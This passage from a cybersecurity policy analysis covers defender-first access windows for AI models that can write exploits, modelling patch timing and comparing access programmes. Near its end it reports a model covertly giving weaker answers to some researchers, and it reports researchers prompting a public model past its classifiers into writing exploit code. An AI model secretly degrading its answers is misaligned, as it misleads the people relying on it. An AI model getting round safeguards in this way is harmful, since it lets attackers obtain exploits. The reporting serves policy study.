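The failure on Chrome is reassuring only for now. Ament and colleagues thought better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might succeed, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro a few days later.

Keeping source code private may not close the gap. Xiao and colleagues tested Mythos Preview on 21 fixed flaws in the core of Windows, giving it only the compiled program files and Microsoft's public notices. It built complete exploits for eight of them, at an average of about $2,000 each. All 21 flaws let someone with limited access to a machine take full control of it, so an attacker would need another way in first. Epoch AI hasn't tested whether open-weight models can build such exploits for closed-source software.

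The Windows test also casts doubt on the common practice of installing patches for the most dangerous flaws first when there are too many patches to handle. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview triggered 13 of them. Microsoft based its ratings on what human researchers find difficult, and a model may not find the same things difficult.

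During a capability embargo, defenders create patch gaps themselves. Each flaw they fix with the restricted model leaves a clue in public code, and an attacker can follow that clue with a weaker model than the one that found the flaw. GLM-5.3 scored slightly below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's hacking index. The embargo therefore protects a flaw well while it's secret and much less well once the fix is public, whatever the gap between the best models.

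Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, moving them from test versions to release faster, and not publishing several fixes at once if an attacker could combine the flaws they fix. They built their exploits in under two days, so even weekly updates leave time for an attack.

### Browsers, hospitals and abandoned code

Firefox is close to the best case for defenders because it downloads updates in the background and the user only has to restart it. Well-managed company computers can come close. Xiao and colleagues use Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's service for updating company machines automatically, as an example of fast patching. The service typically offers an update to 90% of a company's enrolled devices within seven days and forces a restart on day 11.

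Servers and network equipment are much slower, because somebody has to test the patch and schedule an interruption. The table shows how long organisations took to fix three flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, from Qualys's figures:

| Flaw in | What it runs | Median days to fix | Mean days to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring (the "Spring4Shell" flaw) | Business applications written in Java | about 49 | 266 |
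| Cisco IOS XE | Routers and switches | 232 | 263 |
| ActiveMQ | Servers that pass messages between programs | 530 | 459 |

Most machines with the Spring4Shell flaw were patched in weeks, but the usual long tail of slower ones raised the mean to nine months. For the Cisco and ActiveMQ flaws, the median patching time is longer than six months, so slow patching isn't confined to a few neglected machines. Qualys picked these as examples of bad cases, so they shouldn't be treated as typical of all servers.

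Industrial control systems, medical devices and internet-connected gadgets can take even longer to patch. A factory may allow changes only during a planned shutdown, and a hospital often can't install anything on a scanner until the manufacturer approves it. Many such devices run software that only the manufacturer can update. Xiao and colleagues expect these systems to become more exposed as exploits get cheaper, but they give no patching rates, and the corporate data above gives little information about them. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart note that phone operating systems and router firmware have patch gaps too.

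Abandoned open-source code is the worst case. The RAND study called a flaw "immortal" if the vendor no longer maintains the product, because no fix will ever come. A model can find flaws in abandoned code as easily as in other code, and can probably also write a patch. But without a maintainer, no one will accept or ship the patch, and companies that built the code into their own products may not know they use it.

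### How much a six-month window can protect

Suppose the window lasts 180 days. A vendor takes 52 days to ship a fix after receiving a report, as in Project Zero's data, and organisations then install it at the speed of Qualys's curve. The share of machines with the fix when the window closes depends heavily on when the vendor learned of the flaw:

| Day the vendor receives the report | Day the fix ships | Days left to install it | Machines protected by day 180 |
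|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 82 | 98 | about 88% |
| 100 | 152 | 28 | about 65% |
| 120 | 172 | 8 | just under 40% |
| After 128 | After 180 | None | None |

If defenders report flaws at a steady pace throughout the six months, the fix for the average flaw reaches a little over half of the vulnerable machines by the end. If they report every flaw in the first month, it reaches nearly nine in ten. The difference comes entirely from how much time is left after each report, so a report sent in month five does almost no good before the window closes.

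These figures are rough, and for company systems they are more likely to be too high than too low. The curve describes flaws that CISA has just flagged as under attack, and organisations have less reason to hurry to fix a flaw that nobody has exploited. The 52 days also apply only if the vendor looks at the report promptly, and every flaw that the maintainers don't get round to confirming counts as zero. However, if vendors wrote patches faster and shipped them in 20 days rather than 52, the steady-pace figure would rise to about 70%.

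Browsers and automatically managed PCs should do much better than the table's figures suggest. With weekly releases and a forced restart, a fix finished a month before the window closes should reach nearly everyone, so maintainers of these products can use about five of the six months to find and fix flaws. For ordinary business servers, the range of roughly half to nine tenths is reasonable for planning, for flaws that do get fixed.

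The median time to patch the Cisco flaw was nearly eight months. Equipment that takes that long to patch would still be mostly unpatched after a six-month embargo, even if the fix were ready on the first day. Extending the embargo to seven months, the top of the estimated range for the open-weight lag, wouldn't change that. Owners of such equipment have to assume that attackers will get a comparable model while the flaws are still there.

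## Calculating whether the window helps and how long it should be

Open-weight models have recently caught up in hacking ability after four to seven months. In six months, a fix reaches between half and nine tenths of ordinary business machines. To choose the length of a defender window, a developer also needs to know what attackers do in the meantime and what is lost by delaying. Two papers from 2026 try to combine these factors. Landolt and colleagues model the window as a race between attackers and defenders on each flaw and calculate its best length. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, asks how likely defenders are to finish before attackers get the capability some other way.

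### A race on each flaw

In Landolt and colleagues' game, the developer of a new model first decides for how many weeks only the defender may use it. During those weeks, the attacker must use the previous generation. One attacker and one defender play for 48 weeks over up to three flaws. Each week, each player tries one step on one flaw, and the probability that the step succeeds depends on the model that player has.

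Once the defender has found the flaw and written, tested and shipped a patch, another ninth of all machines install it each week, so all of them have it after nine weeks. The attacker can find the flaw and write an exploit, or wait for the patch and build an exploit from it. Once the exploit is ready, the attacker can strike every week. A strike does one unit of damage if no machine has the patch, and proportionally less as the patch spreads.

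The developer chooses the window *W* that maximises *u(W) − cW*, where *u(W)* is the defender's welfare and *c* is the developer's loss from each week of delay. The defender's welfare is minus the sum of the expected damage and a small penalty for each step the defender takes. The defender's chances of success are *κ_new* throughout, while the attacker's are *κ_prev* before week *W* and *κ_new* afterwards.

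Nobody has measured these chances, so the team asked a panel of five AI "experts", all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, to estimate them from benchmark results. These are some of the estimates:

| Chance of success in one week | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw (either side) | 7% | 22% | 31% |
| Write an exploit | 4% | 14% | 26% |
| Build an exploit from a shipped patch | 6% | 17% | 29% |
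| Write a patch | 9% | 24% | 31% |
| Test a patch | 12% | 29% | 37% |

A step with a 25% chance of success each week takes four weeks on average, and in general a step with chance *κ* takes *1/κ* weeks. Adding up the steps for a single flaw, and counting one week for shipping, shows why the window matters:

| Who has Mythos Preview | Exploit ready after | Patch shipped after |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (both sides use Opus 4.6) | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
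| Both sides | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Only the defender | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

If the attacker and the defender both get the new model, both work faster, but the attacker's lead grows from about a week and a half to three weeks. If only the defender gets it, the patch comes out a week and a half before the exploit.

Landolt and colleagues attribute the attacker's lead to the defender's extra steps, but it depends just as much on the panel's estimates. If both sides used GPT-4o, the defender would ship a patch after about 35 weeks and the attacker would be ready after 39, so the defender would win on average despite the extra steps. The attacker is ahead from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards because the estimated chance of writing an exploit has risen more than sixfold since GPT-4o, while the estimated chances of writing and testing a patch have only about tripled. If AI helps more with patching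 than the panel estimated, the case for a window is weaker.

### What the game predicts

When both sides always have the same model, four generations of progress from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raise the attack frequency from 0.27 to 0.34. The defender's welfare hardly changes, rising from −13.79 to −13.22, which amounts to about 4% less damage.

*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) gets a similar result from a different model, in which flaws wait in a queue. When AI makes both attack and defence four times as fast, the typical number of open flaws stays the same, but attackers exploit flaws four times as often.

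If attackers stay on Opus 4.6 while defenders have Mythos Preview, welfare improves to −9.47 and the attack frequency drops to 0.26. The developer can get most of this benefit without keeping the gap open for the whole game. With two flaws, the best window is 24 weeks, which lowers the attack frequency to 0.27 and recovers 3.48 of the 3.75 points of welfare.

With one flaw, the best window is only 12 weeks. To test this version, Landolt and colleagues drew new success rates 150 times for each new model, within the spread of the panel's estimates, and solved the game again each time. The middle columns below give the median window and the range covering the middle 80% of draws. The last column gives the average time to ship one patch with the newer model, calculated from the panel's rates.

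| New model (previous model) | Draws favouring a window | Median window | Middle 80% | Time to ship a patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (GPT-4o) | 87% | 25 weeks | 8–36 | 21 weeks |
| Opus 4.5 (o4-mini) | 85% | 19 weeks | 9–25 | 15 weeks |
| Opus 4.6 (Opus 4.5) | 80% | 11 weeks | 2–15 | 13 weeks |
| Mythos Preview (Opus 4.6) | 95% | 12 weeks | 9–15 | 10 weeks |

In three of the four rows, the best window is two to four weeks longer than it takes to ship a patch. The exception is Opus 4.6, which was only a small improvement on its predecessor. A second flaw doubles the window because the defender can take only one step a week and needs about 20 weeks to ship two patches. The best policy in the game is roughly to hold the model back until the defender has shipped its patches, and then a little longer.

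That is sensible advice, but it doesn't give a number of weeks for a real window. The game covers at most three flaws because the calculation grows exponentially with the number of flaws. Defenders in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000, and thousands of maintainers could work on them at the same time.

### How far to trust the 24 weeks

The 24-week result also depends on the cost of delay, which Landolt and colleagues chose. A developer that loses nothing by waiting would wait much longer, and one that loses a lot would release at once. The team found the range of costs in which the best window was neither zero nor the full 48 weeks, and set the cost inside that range, at 0.05 units a week, so a moderate window was partly built in. They say the calculation supports a strategy, not a precise duration.

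The speed at which patches spread is the only input that comes from real-world data, and Landolt and colleagues seem to have set it too fast. Edgescan's *2025 Vulnerability Statistics Report* (2025) found that software companies take an average of 63 days to fix a flaw, but Landolt and colleagues used 63 days as the time until *every* machine has the patch. If a patch spreads evenly over that period, the average machine gets it after about 32 days, half Edgescan's figure. Software companies were also the fastest of the 14 industries in the data.

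The method behind the AI panel has done fairly well in tests. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) had such panels predict how well AI agents would score on three hacking benchmarks, given the scores of other agents. The two strongest models they tested were off by about 4 to 6 percentage points on average, far less than simple guesses based on averages. The AI panels also mostly agreed with human security experts in two surveys, but differed on numbers such as how many attackers there would be.

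But predicting one missing benchmark score from a table of others is easier than estimating how often an attacker succeeds in a week, and nobody can check the attack estimate. Disagreement within the panel is also a poor measure of its uncertainty. In one survey, five "experts" running on the same model differed by 2.4 points in the first round and by 0.5 after discussion, while the same "expert" running on different models still differed by 4.4 points. Landolt and colleagues ran the whole panel on one model, so their figure of 80 to 95% of draws probably overstates how robust the result is.

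The panel put the chance of building an exploit from a shipped patch at 17% a week for an attacker with Opus 4.6, which already looks too low for some software. In Epoch AI's Firefox experiment, GLM-5.3 built an exploit from public fixes in less than two days. Landolt and colleagues found that this rate matters least of the five, but they used values close to the chance of writing an exploit from scratch. If attackers can reliably build an exploit from a patch within days, shipping the patch quickly protects only the machines that install it just as quickly.

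### When attackers find a substitute

The game's most serious weakness is its assumption that attackers have no other way to get the new capability. Until the window closes, they stay on the old model whatever anyone else releases. In reality, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and comparable open-weight models followed after five to seven months. A 24-week window ends after about five and a half months, within that period. If an equally good open-weight model came out in week 16, the last eight weeks would still cost the developer money but would no longer provide the protective gap that the game assumes.

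Commey's analysis focuses on these other routes. Attackers might steal the weights, distil a rival's model, buy access through intermediaries or download an open-weight model, and the first route that works gives them a substitute. A window gives defenders a head start only if they have protection in place before attackers get a substitute and before the public release.

Restriction can even hurt defenders more than attackers, if well-funded attackers find substitutes faster than defenders outside the chosen group do. Commey then asks how much a public release would add for each group. Suppose half of the outside defenders and 60% of the skilled attackers would have a substitute after a year anyway. A release would then give the capability to the other half of the defenders but only to the remaining 40% of the attackers. Amateur attackers complicate this argument because few of them would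 find a substitute, so a release would give the capability to nearly all of them.

### The chance that protection comes first

Commey's formula for the window gives the chance that defenders finish their protections before attackers have a substitute for the withheld capability. For each day of the window, it multiplies the chance that defenders finish that day by the chance that attackers still have no substitute, then adds up the results.

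Let *μ* be the rate at which defenders finish, so that they take *1/μ* years on average. Let *λ* be the rate at which attackers find a substitute (this has nothing to do with the *λ* in the formula for disclosure deadlines), and let *τ* be the length of the window in years. If both waiting times are exponential, which means that the event is equally likely to happen on any day if it hasn't happened yet, then defenders finish around time *t* with probability density *μe^(−μt)*. Attackers still have nothing at that time with probability *e^(−λt)*. Integrating the product from 0 to *τ* gives:

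*P = μ/(μ+λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ))*

The first factor is the defenders' chance of winning if the window never ended. The second is the chance that either side has finished before the window closes.

For hacking, six months is a reasonable average lag based on measurements by AISI and Epoch AI, so *λ* = 2 a year. If the window is also half a year and defenders need 63 days on average, *μ* is 365/63, or about 5.8. The first factor is then 5.8/7.8 = 0.74 and the second is 0.98, so the chance that protection comes first is about 0.73. If defenders instead need a year on average, *μ* is 1, and the chance falls to 1/3 × 0.78, or about 0.26.

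The same calculation for other windows shows how little the length matters compared with the defenders' speed:

| Average time to deploy protection | 3-month window | 6-month window | 12-month window | No end date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 63 days | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 6 months | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 1 year | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.33 |

Doubling a six-month window raises defenders' chance of success by about one percentage point if they need 63 days to deploy. Defenders who need a year would gain 6 points from the longer window, but 17 from halving their deployment time. However long the window lasts, defenders' chance of success can't be better than even unless they deploy faster than attackers find substitutes.

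The 0.73 is too high because the 63 days cover only part of the defenders' job. Edgescan starts counting when somebody detects a flaw in a company's systems and stops when the fix is in place and checked. During a capability embargo, somebody first has to find the flaw with the restricted model, and the vendor has to write the patch. Adding the 52 days that vendors took on average to fix flaws reported by Google's Project Zero lowers the chance to a little over a half, even without counting the time needed to find the flaw.

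In Edgescan's newer edition, the *2026 Vulnerability Statistics Report* (2026), software companies' time has fallen to 53 days, while construction companies take 123. With the same lag and window, these times give 0.77 for software and 0.55 for construction. Large companies left 37% of a year's flaws open, down from 45%.

The exponential assumption, by contrast, probably understates the chance that defenders finish first. With an average lag of six months, it implies a 15% chance that attackers have a substitute within the first month, and a 37% chance that they still have none after six. Open-weight releases have been more regular than that. If a substitute always took exactly six months, defenders who need 63 days would finish first with probability 0.94 instead of 0.73, and those who need a year with probability 0.39 instead of 0.26. But attackers could steal a closed model or get round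 its safeguards at any time, so the true probabilities are probably somewhere between these estimates.

The formula can also suggest how long the window should be. Suppose protecting systems first has value *V* and each year of delay loses value *c*. The best window is then *ln(μV/c)/(μ+λ)* years, or zero if that is negative. If defenders need 63 days, the best window is about 82 days when a year's delay loses as much value as protecting systems first provides, and about 147 days when it loses a quarter as much. If defenders need a year, the best window is zero in the first case and about 169 days in the second. The result depends heavily on *V/c*, and nobody has a good estimate of that ratio.

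### Four ways to release a model

Whether to have a window at all is a wider question, and Commey compares four policies:

- **Controlled access:** the developer keeps the weights and decides who uses the model.
- **Defender-first window:** selected defenders get the model early, and the public gets it later.
- **Safeguarded open weights:** the developer publishes the weights at once, with safeguards that skilled users can remove.
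- **Minimally restricted open weights:** the developer publishes them at once with almost no safeguards.

Each policy's score adds up its benefits to users over time and subtracts the harm from attackers, with future years counting for less. Publishing weights also lowers the score by a one-off amount, because nobody can recall them. With Commey's starting values, the defender-first window scores highest, at −1.07 against −1.11 for safeguarded open weights. The best window under these values lasts 1.72 years, but Commey capped windows at two years and warns against treating the figure as a recommendation. In the starting values, Commey also assumes that attackers need just over a year to find a substitute, about twice the lag measured for hacking.

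Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, and repeated this with narrower and wider ranges for every input. The table shows how often each policy came out best. For the narrower ranges, the paper doesn't give separate counts for the window and safeguarded open weights, but it reports that safeguarded open weights came out best more often.

| Best policy | Narrow ranges | Middle ranges | Wide ranges |
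|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | 7.7% | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Defender-first window | 91.8% together with the next row | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Safeguarded open weights | (see above) | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | 0.5% | 6.8% | 10.6% |

These figures show how much of the chosen ranges favours each policy, not the probability that a policy is right. Controlled access wins four times as often with the wide ranges as with the narrow ones. Many wins are also by tiny margins. Of the window's 642 wins with the middle ranges, 118 were by less than 0.01.

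Whether controlled access is the best policy depends most on the assumptions about misuse by amateurs. It is best in 2.5% of cases in the quarter with the least misuse and 38.2% in the quarter with the most. Going from slow to fast substitution by skilled attackers only lowers that share from 25.3% to 12.9%. So even a perfect measurement of the open-weight lag wouldn't settle which policy is best.

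The comparison also doesn't fit well with what companies like Anthropic do. In Commey's model, the window ends when the developer publishes the weights. Anthropic instead ended the restriction on its AI model by selling access to everyone while still blocking dangerous hacking requests. That is closer to controlled access with many more users, and the comparison doesn't include it as a separate option.

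### Which inputs anyone has measured

| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Time until a comparable open-weight model | Measured for hacking, on a few models and tests |
| Time until attackers get a substitute by any route | Not measured; theft and misuse of closed models could make it shorter, and the need for costly hardware could make it longer |
| Time for companies to install a fix | Measured, but mostly for flaws they did fix |
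| Time from getting the model to having protection in place | Not measured; Commey assumes about five months |
| Weekly chances of finding, exploiting and patching a flaw | Estimated by an AI panel from benchmarks |
| Cost of delay | Chosen by the researchers in both papers |
| Harm from amateur attackers, and benefits of wide access | Chosen by Commey |

Commey argues that developers should start recording the missing figures, such as how long recipients take to produce a working fix after getting access. Without them, nobody can tell a real head start from privileged access that protected no one. Anthropic and its partners could fill in much of the fourth row from Project Glasswing's records.

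### What both models leave out

Neither model includes a backlog of reports. A defender in Landolt and colleagues' game never has more than three flaws to deal with, and Commey treats deployment as a single event. Real maintainers get reports faster than they can read them. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models this by limiting repair capacity and making the sorting of reports worse under overload, and concludes that finding flaws faster isn't enough to protect anyone. If a restricted model floods maintainers with reports, the average time to protection grows during the window, and the chance calculated above falls.

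The number of attackers is fixed too. In *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), each unpatched flaw attracts more attackers the longer it stays open. Defenders in that model have to speed up both finding and patching, because attackers overtake them if either lags. Both window models also ignore flaws in software written after the window ends, when everyone may have the capability.

The two papers disagree about whether developers are likely to make the window too short or too long. Landolt and colleagues expect it to be too short, because the developer bears the cost of waiting while others get much of the benefit. Commey points out that a developer also earns money from exclusive access and keeps customers dependent on it, so it may restrict a model for longer than is good for everyone else. Both could be right about different companies, or about the same company at different times.

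Landolt and colleagues also assume only one defender, who gets the model on the first day and whose patches eventually reach everyone. Commey does account for limited coverage, assuming that selected defenders reach about half as much of the ecosystem as a public release would. A 73% chance of finishing first applies only to the systems that the chosen recipients protect, and other systems get no head start.

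## Choosing who gets access during the window

Who gets the model matters as much as how long the window lasts. The developer has to decide how many recipients to admit, what evidence to require, whether to give them the model or run it for them, how closely to monitor them, and whether they must share what they learn with others.

### From open promotion to near-total denial

Policy researchers use the term "differential access" for shaping access to AI so that defenders benefit more than attackers. There are three broad approaches:

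- **Promote access.** The developer makes the capability widely available, perhaps as open weights, and helps defenders adopt it. This suits capabilities that add little danger, for instance because open-weight models already have them.
- **Manage access.** The developer checks who its users are, gives different users different controls, and monitors them.
- **Deny by default.** Only a few carefully vetted defenders get in. At the extreme, only the developer and governments can use the model.

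The more dangerous the capability, the stronger the case for limiting access to a few defenders. But defenders also differ in how many people depend on them and in how well they can use and guard a powerful model. A browser maker has many users and the skills to use the model and keep it secure. A small water utility is critical to its town but may have nobody who could use a model that writes exploits, or even keep the login safe. A freelance bug hunter protects few systems directly, but their bug reports benefit everyone who uses the software.

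The browser maker can be given access to the model, and so can the bug hunter, with monitoring. The utility is better off having a trusted operator run the model against its network and give it a list of weaknesses to fix. This can work even when almost everyone is denied access, because the utility never uses the model directly.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic began with fairly restricted access to Mythos Preview in April 2026. Its eleven launch partners were all American: the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the network-equipment maker Cisco, the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom, the bank JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, and the software and cloud companies Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, to scan their own code and open-source projects.

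Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits, or about $2 million for each of the first 50 or so organisations. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also gave $4 million in cash to open-source security groups, with $2.5 million going through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. That would pay about 20 engineers for one year at $200,000 each. Fixing flaws soon became the bottleneck, so the cash was probably too small relative to the credits.

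The sharing requirements were light. Partners would exchange information and best practices "to the extent they're able", and Anthropic would report publicly within 90 days. Stricter requirements would have been hard to get, since companies don't want to circulate lists of their own unfixed flaws. But a developer could require recipients to report how many flaws they had fixed and how long each fix took, which would not reveal what the flaws were. Commey has called for records of this kind.

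On 2 June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries, including power, water, healthcare and communications providers. It chose organisations whose code could cause a catastrophe if attackers broke into it. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet security requirements before getting access.

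That criterion protects many people per recipient, which makes sense when places are scarce. Places were scarce partly because computing power was limited, which the White House reportedly cited as a reason for stalling a wider rollout, according to *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026). Still, Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need such tools eventually, too many to pick by hand.

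### OpenAI's trusted access

OpenAI began closer to the middle of the range. Its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot in February, two months before Glasswing. In April it added tiers that gave users with stronger verification access to more powerful tools, up to a model called GPT-5.4-Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's much smaller group. Anthropic chose organisations by what they protected, whereas OpenAI mostly asked applicants to show who they were and what work they did. OpenAI's method scales better, but an identity check can't show what someone intends to do.

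By May there were three levels of access, which OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates with a known flaw in a web framework. If an ordinary user asks for a working exploit, GPT-5.5 declines or offers safer help, such as a tool that checks for vulnerable versions. For a user with trusted access, it writes the exploit and tests it on a deliberately vulnerable sample program, but refuses to attack a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, reserved for specialists, will build that attack too.

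GPT-5.5-Cyber was hardly more skilled than GPT-5.5. OpenAI had mainly trained it to refuse less, so approved users gained permission more than ability. In return, OpenAI required users of its most permissive models to protect their accounts with phishing-resistant logins.

In August, OpenAI reorganised the scheme into Daybreak Blue, for defensive work, and Daybreak Red, which also covers offensive testing. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* reports how often each model completed a set of sensitive requests, such as building a chain of exploits or bypassing a login:

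| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, general public | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95% |

The Blue tier removes the automated screening of requests, but the model's training still makes it refuse nearly all exploit-writing tasks. The barrier that matters for these tasks is therefore between Blue and Red. Both tiers require identity checks, continuous monitoring and legally binding agreements, according to *Access Restricted to Vetted Partners*.

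### One model, two products

On 9 June, Anthropic split one model into Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for vetted partners. This let it sell the model widely while withholding its hacking skills from the public during the window. Both versions cost the same, less than half the price of Mythos Preview.

The split works only if the classifiers on Fable 5 catch dangerous requests. Anthropic set them to also block many requests that were probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. Someone who finds a small gap therefore usually gets an answer that wouldn't have helped an attacker anyway. The margin also means that some legitimate questions from ordinary programmers and security staff go to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also began keeping customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to get around the safeguards.

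Fable 5 also gave deliberately weaker answers to some AI researchers, including people Anthropic suspected of trying to copy the model, without telling them. Researchers accused the company of "secret sabotage", and it dropped the secrecy within days, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). Visible blocks are annoying, but a defender who runs into one knows to use another tool. A defender who unknowingly gets a weaker answer could wrongly conclude that the code is safe.

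### The June directive

On 2 June, the White House issued an executive order under which developers could voluntarily share new models with the government before release. Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later. Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, then found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several software flaws and writing code that showed how to exploit one of them. Amazon alerted senior White House officials, according to the Stimson Center.

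The government's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The letter didn't explain the security concern in detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic couldn't immediately check users' nationality reliably, so it cut off everyone, including American defenders, who weren't meant to be affected. Its other models stayed available, so partners who still had Mythos Preview could presumably go back to it.

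By the following Monday, more than 100 security leaders and experts had signed an open letter against the order, according to SC Media. *‘Dangerous’ AI Models Are Coming No Matter What* reports that they argued attackers could already get similar results by combining existing models with better tools. In the same article, Chris Wysopal of the security firm Veracode asks whether such a restriction reduces the risk or "mainly slows down the people trying to make systems safer".

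The government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations on 26 June, and more than 100 companies and federal agencies got it back (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Many of Glasswing's other partners, including the foreign ones, were still waiting for Mythos 5 while Anthropic negotiated with the government.

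Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the finding minor, but it named the models, so others with the report could repeat the test. If Anthropic is right, the order withheld nothing that attackers didn't already have. The new classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but interrupts harmless programming work more often.

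Ferren's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War* gives another reported reason for the order, which is that unauthorised people had gained access to restricted models. That would have been a failure of vetting or account security, and withdrawing the public model was a poor remedy.

To get the models back and avoid a repeat, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to major models and to report serious bypasses quickly. It also proposed an industry scale for judging bypasses by how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they unlock, how much effort they take to use, and how easily others can find them. Going by Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score close to zero for added ability.

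Leicht and Phillips-Robins worry that if reporting a dangerous capability can lead to an abrupt shutdown under unknown standards, the next developer may keep quiet, and defenders would lose the early warning they depend on. Anthropic supports giving the government the power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent legal process.

### Where the programmes stood in December

In October, Anthropic replaced its handpicked group with published tiers. Applicants to any tier can use the newest Mythos model, which in December was Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets these terms:

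| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations | About 2 days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks to test systems, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | 2 weeks, but running late |
| Specialized Access | Testing power grids, flight systems or bank transfer networks | Organisations, reviewed with the US government | Up to 25 | No target |

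An independent bug hunter can now apply with a photo ID, a paid subscription and a description of their work, whereas in April they could not ordinarily get access unless they maintained open-source software. Red Team applicants need further credentials, such as a testing accreditation or a recent credit for finding a catalogued flaw. Small testing firms without such credentials can qualify with two certified testers, a business registration at least a year old, public information about their services and proof of recent work. Glasswing's members move to the Specialized tier.

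An October edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists reasons for refusing organisations access, including the risk that a government could force them to hand it over. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. It keeps data from the programme to look for misuse, although some customers have exemptions. Keeping this data is also a risk, because the logs may describe flaws nobody has fixed yet. Anthropic plans to let eligible customers keep the data on systems they control.

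Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of what Mythos Preview cost. There is a parallel programme for life scientists. The page also compares the model with GPT-6 Cyber, the latest of OpenAI's specialist models. By this point the companies' programmes looked much alike. Each had a public model with blocks, a broad tier for defensive work, and a narrower tier for people who attack systems with permission.

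Anthropic has loosened its restriction in stages, with no single end date. Individuals can now get help confirming a flaw, but exploit writing is still limited to vetted organisations. Defenders outside the chosen group had mainly lost the ability to confirm flaws, so Defense Access restores much of what they had lost.

### Giving defenders the results

Many organisations can't use a hacking model even if they qualify for one. In August, Anthropic began offering them the output of its model Mythos 5 through other products. Its scanner, Claude Security, could now use the model to list flaws in a business customer's code and suggest fixes, which a person must approve. Security companies could build similar tools. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that misuse is much less likely when users receive only a patch or an alert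 and can't give the model instructions.

The argument is mostly sound, because a customer can't ask a patching tool to write ransomware. But an attacker could upload somebody else's code and get a useful list of its flaws. Anthropic limits the scanner to code that customers own, though ownership is harder to verify than to require. Attackers can scan open-source code with weaker models anyway, since it is public.

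Security firms can also run the model for clients as a managed service. Their staff give it the instructions, and the client sees only reviewed work. This is probably the most realistic way for a small hospital to benefit, although someone still has to install the fixes.

### Leaks

Each extra recipient raises the chance that access will leak. If each organisation has a 1% chance of letting an outsider in during the window, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is about 40% with 50 organisations and 87% with 200. A developer that expands a programme to 200 organisations should plan for a leak.

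But the outsider would usually get a stolen login, not the model's weights. The developer can cancel a login once it notices the misuse, whereas nobody can take back a published exploit or a copied model. That makes detection speed as important as the number of recipients. Anthropic requires Red Team and Specialized users to have background checks, company-controlled devices and phishing-resistant logins. If an organisation exceeds its limit on users, all of its access stops until it complies.

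Ferren would accept some leaks in order to reach more defenders. Bug-bounty programmes carry a similar risk, since they sometimes expose flaws before anyone has fixed them. Leaks are easier to accept for a capability that confirms flaws than for one that writes exploits automatically, which a single criminal group could use against thousands of targets.

### Small maintainers and foreign defenders

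Anthropic's first criteria favoured big organisations. A volunteer who maintains a small library may protect millions of people without knowing it, because large companies have built the library into their products. These volunteers are the least likely to have background checks or a managed laptop. Anthropic did let open-source maintainers apply from the start, and in August it added $35 million in credits for groups that secure open-source projects. OpenAI offers selected maintainers credits and its own security scanner. Credits help maintainers find and write fixes but don't pay volunteers to read the results.

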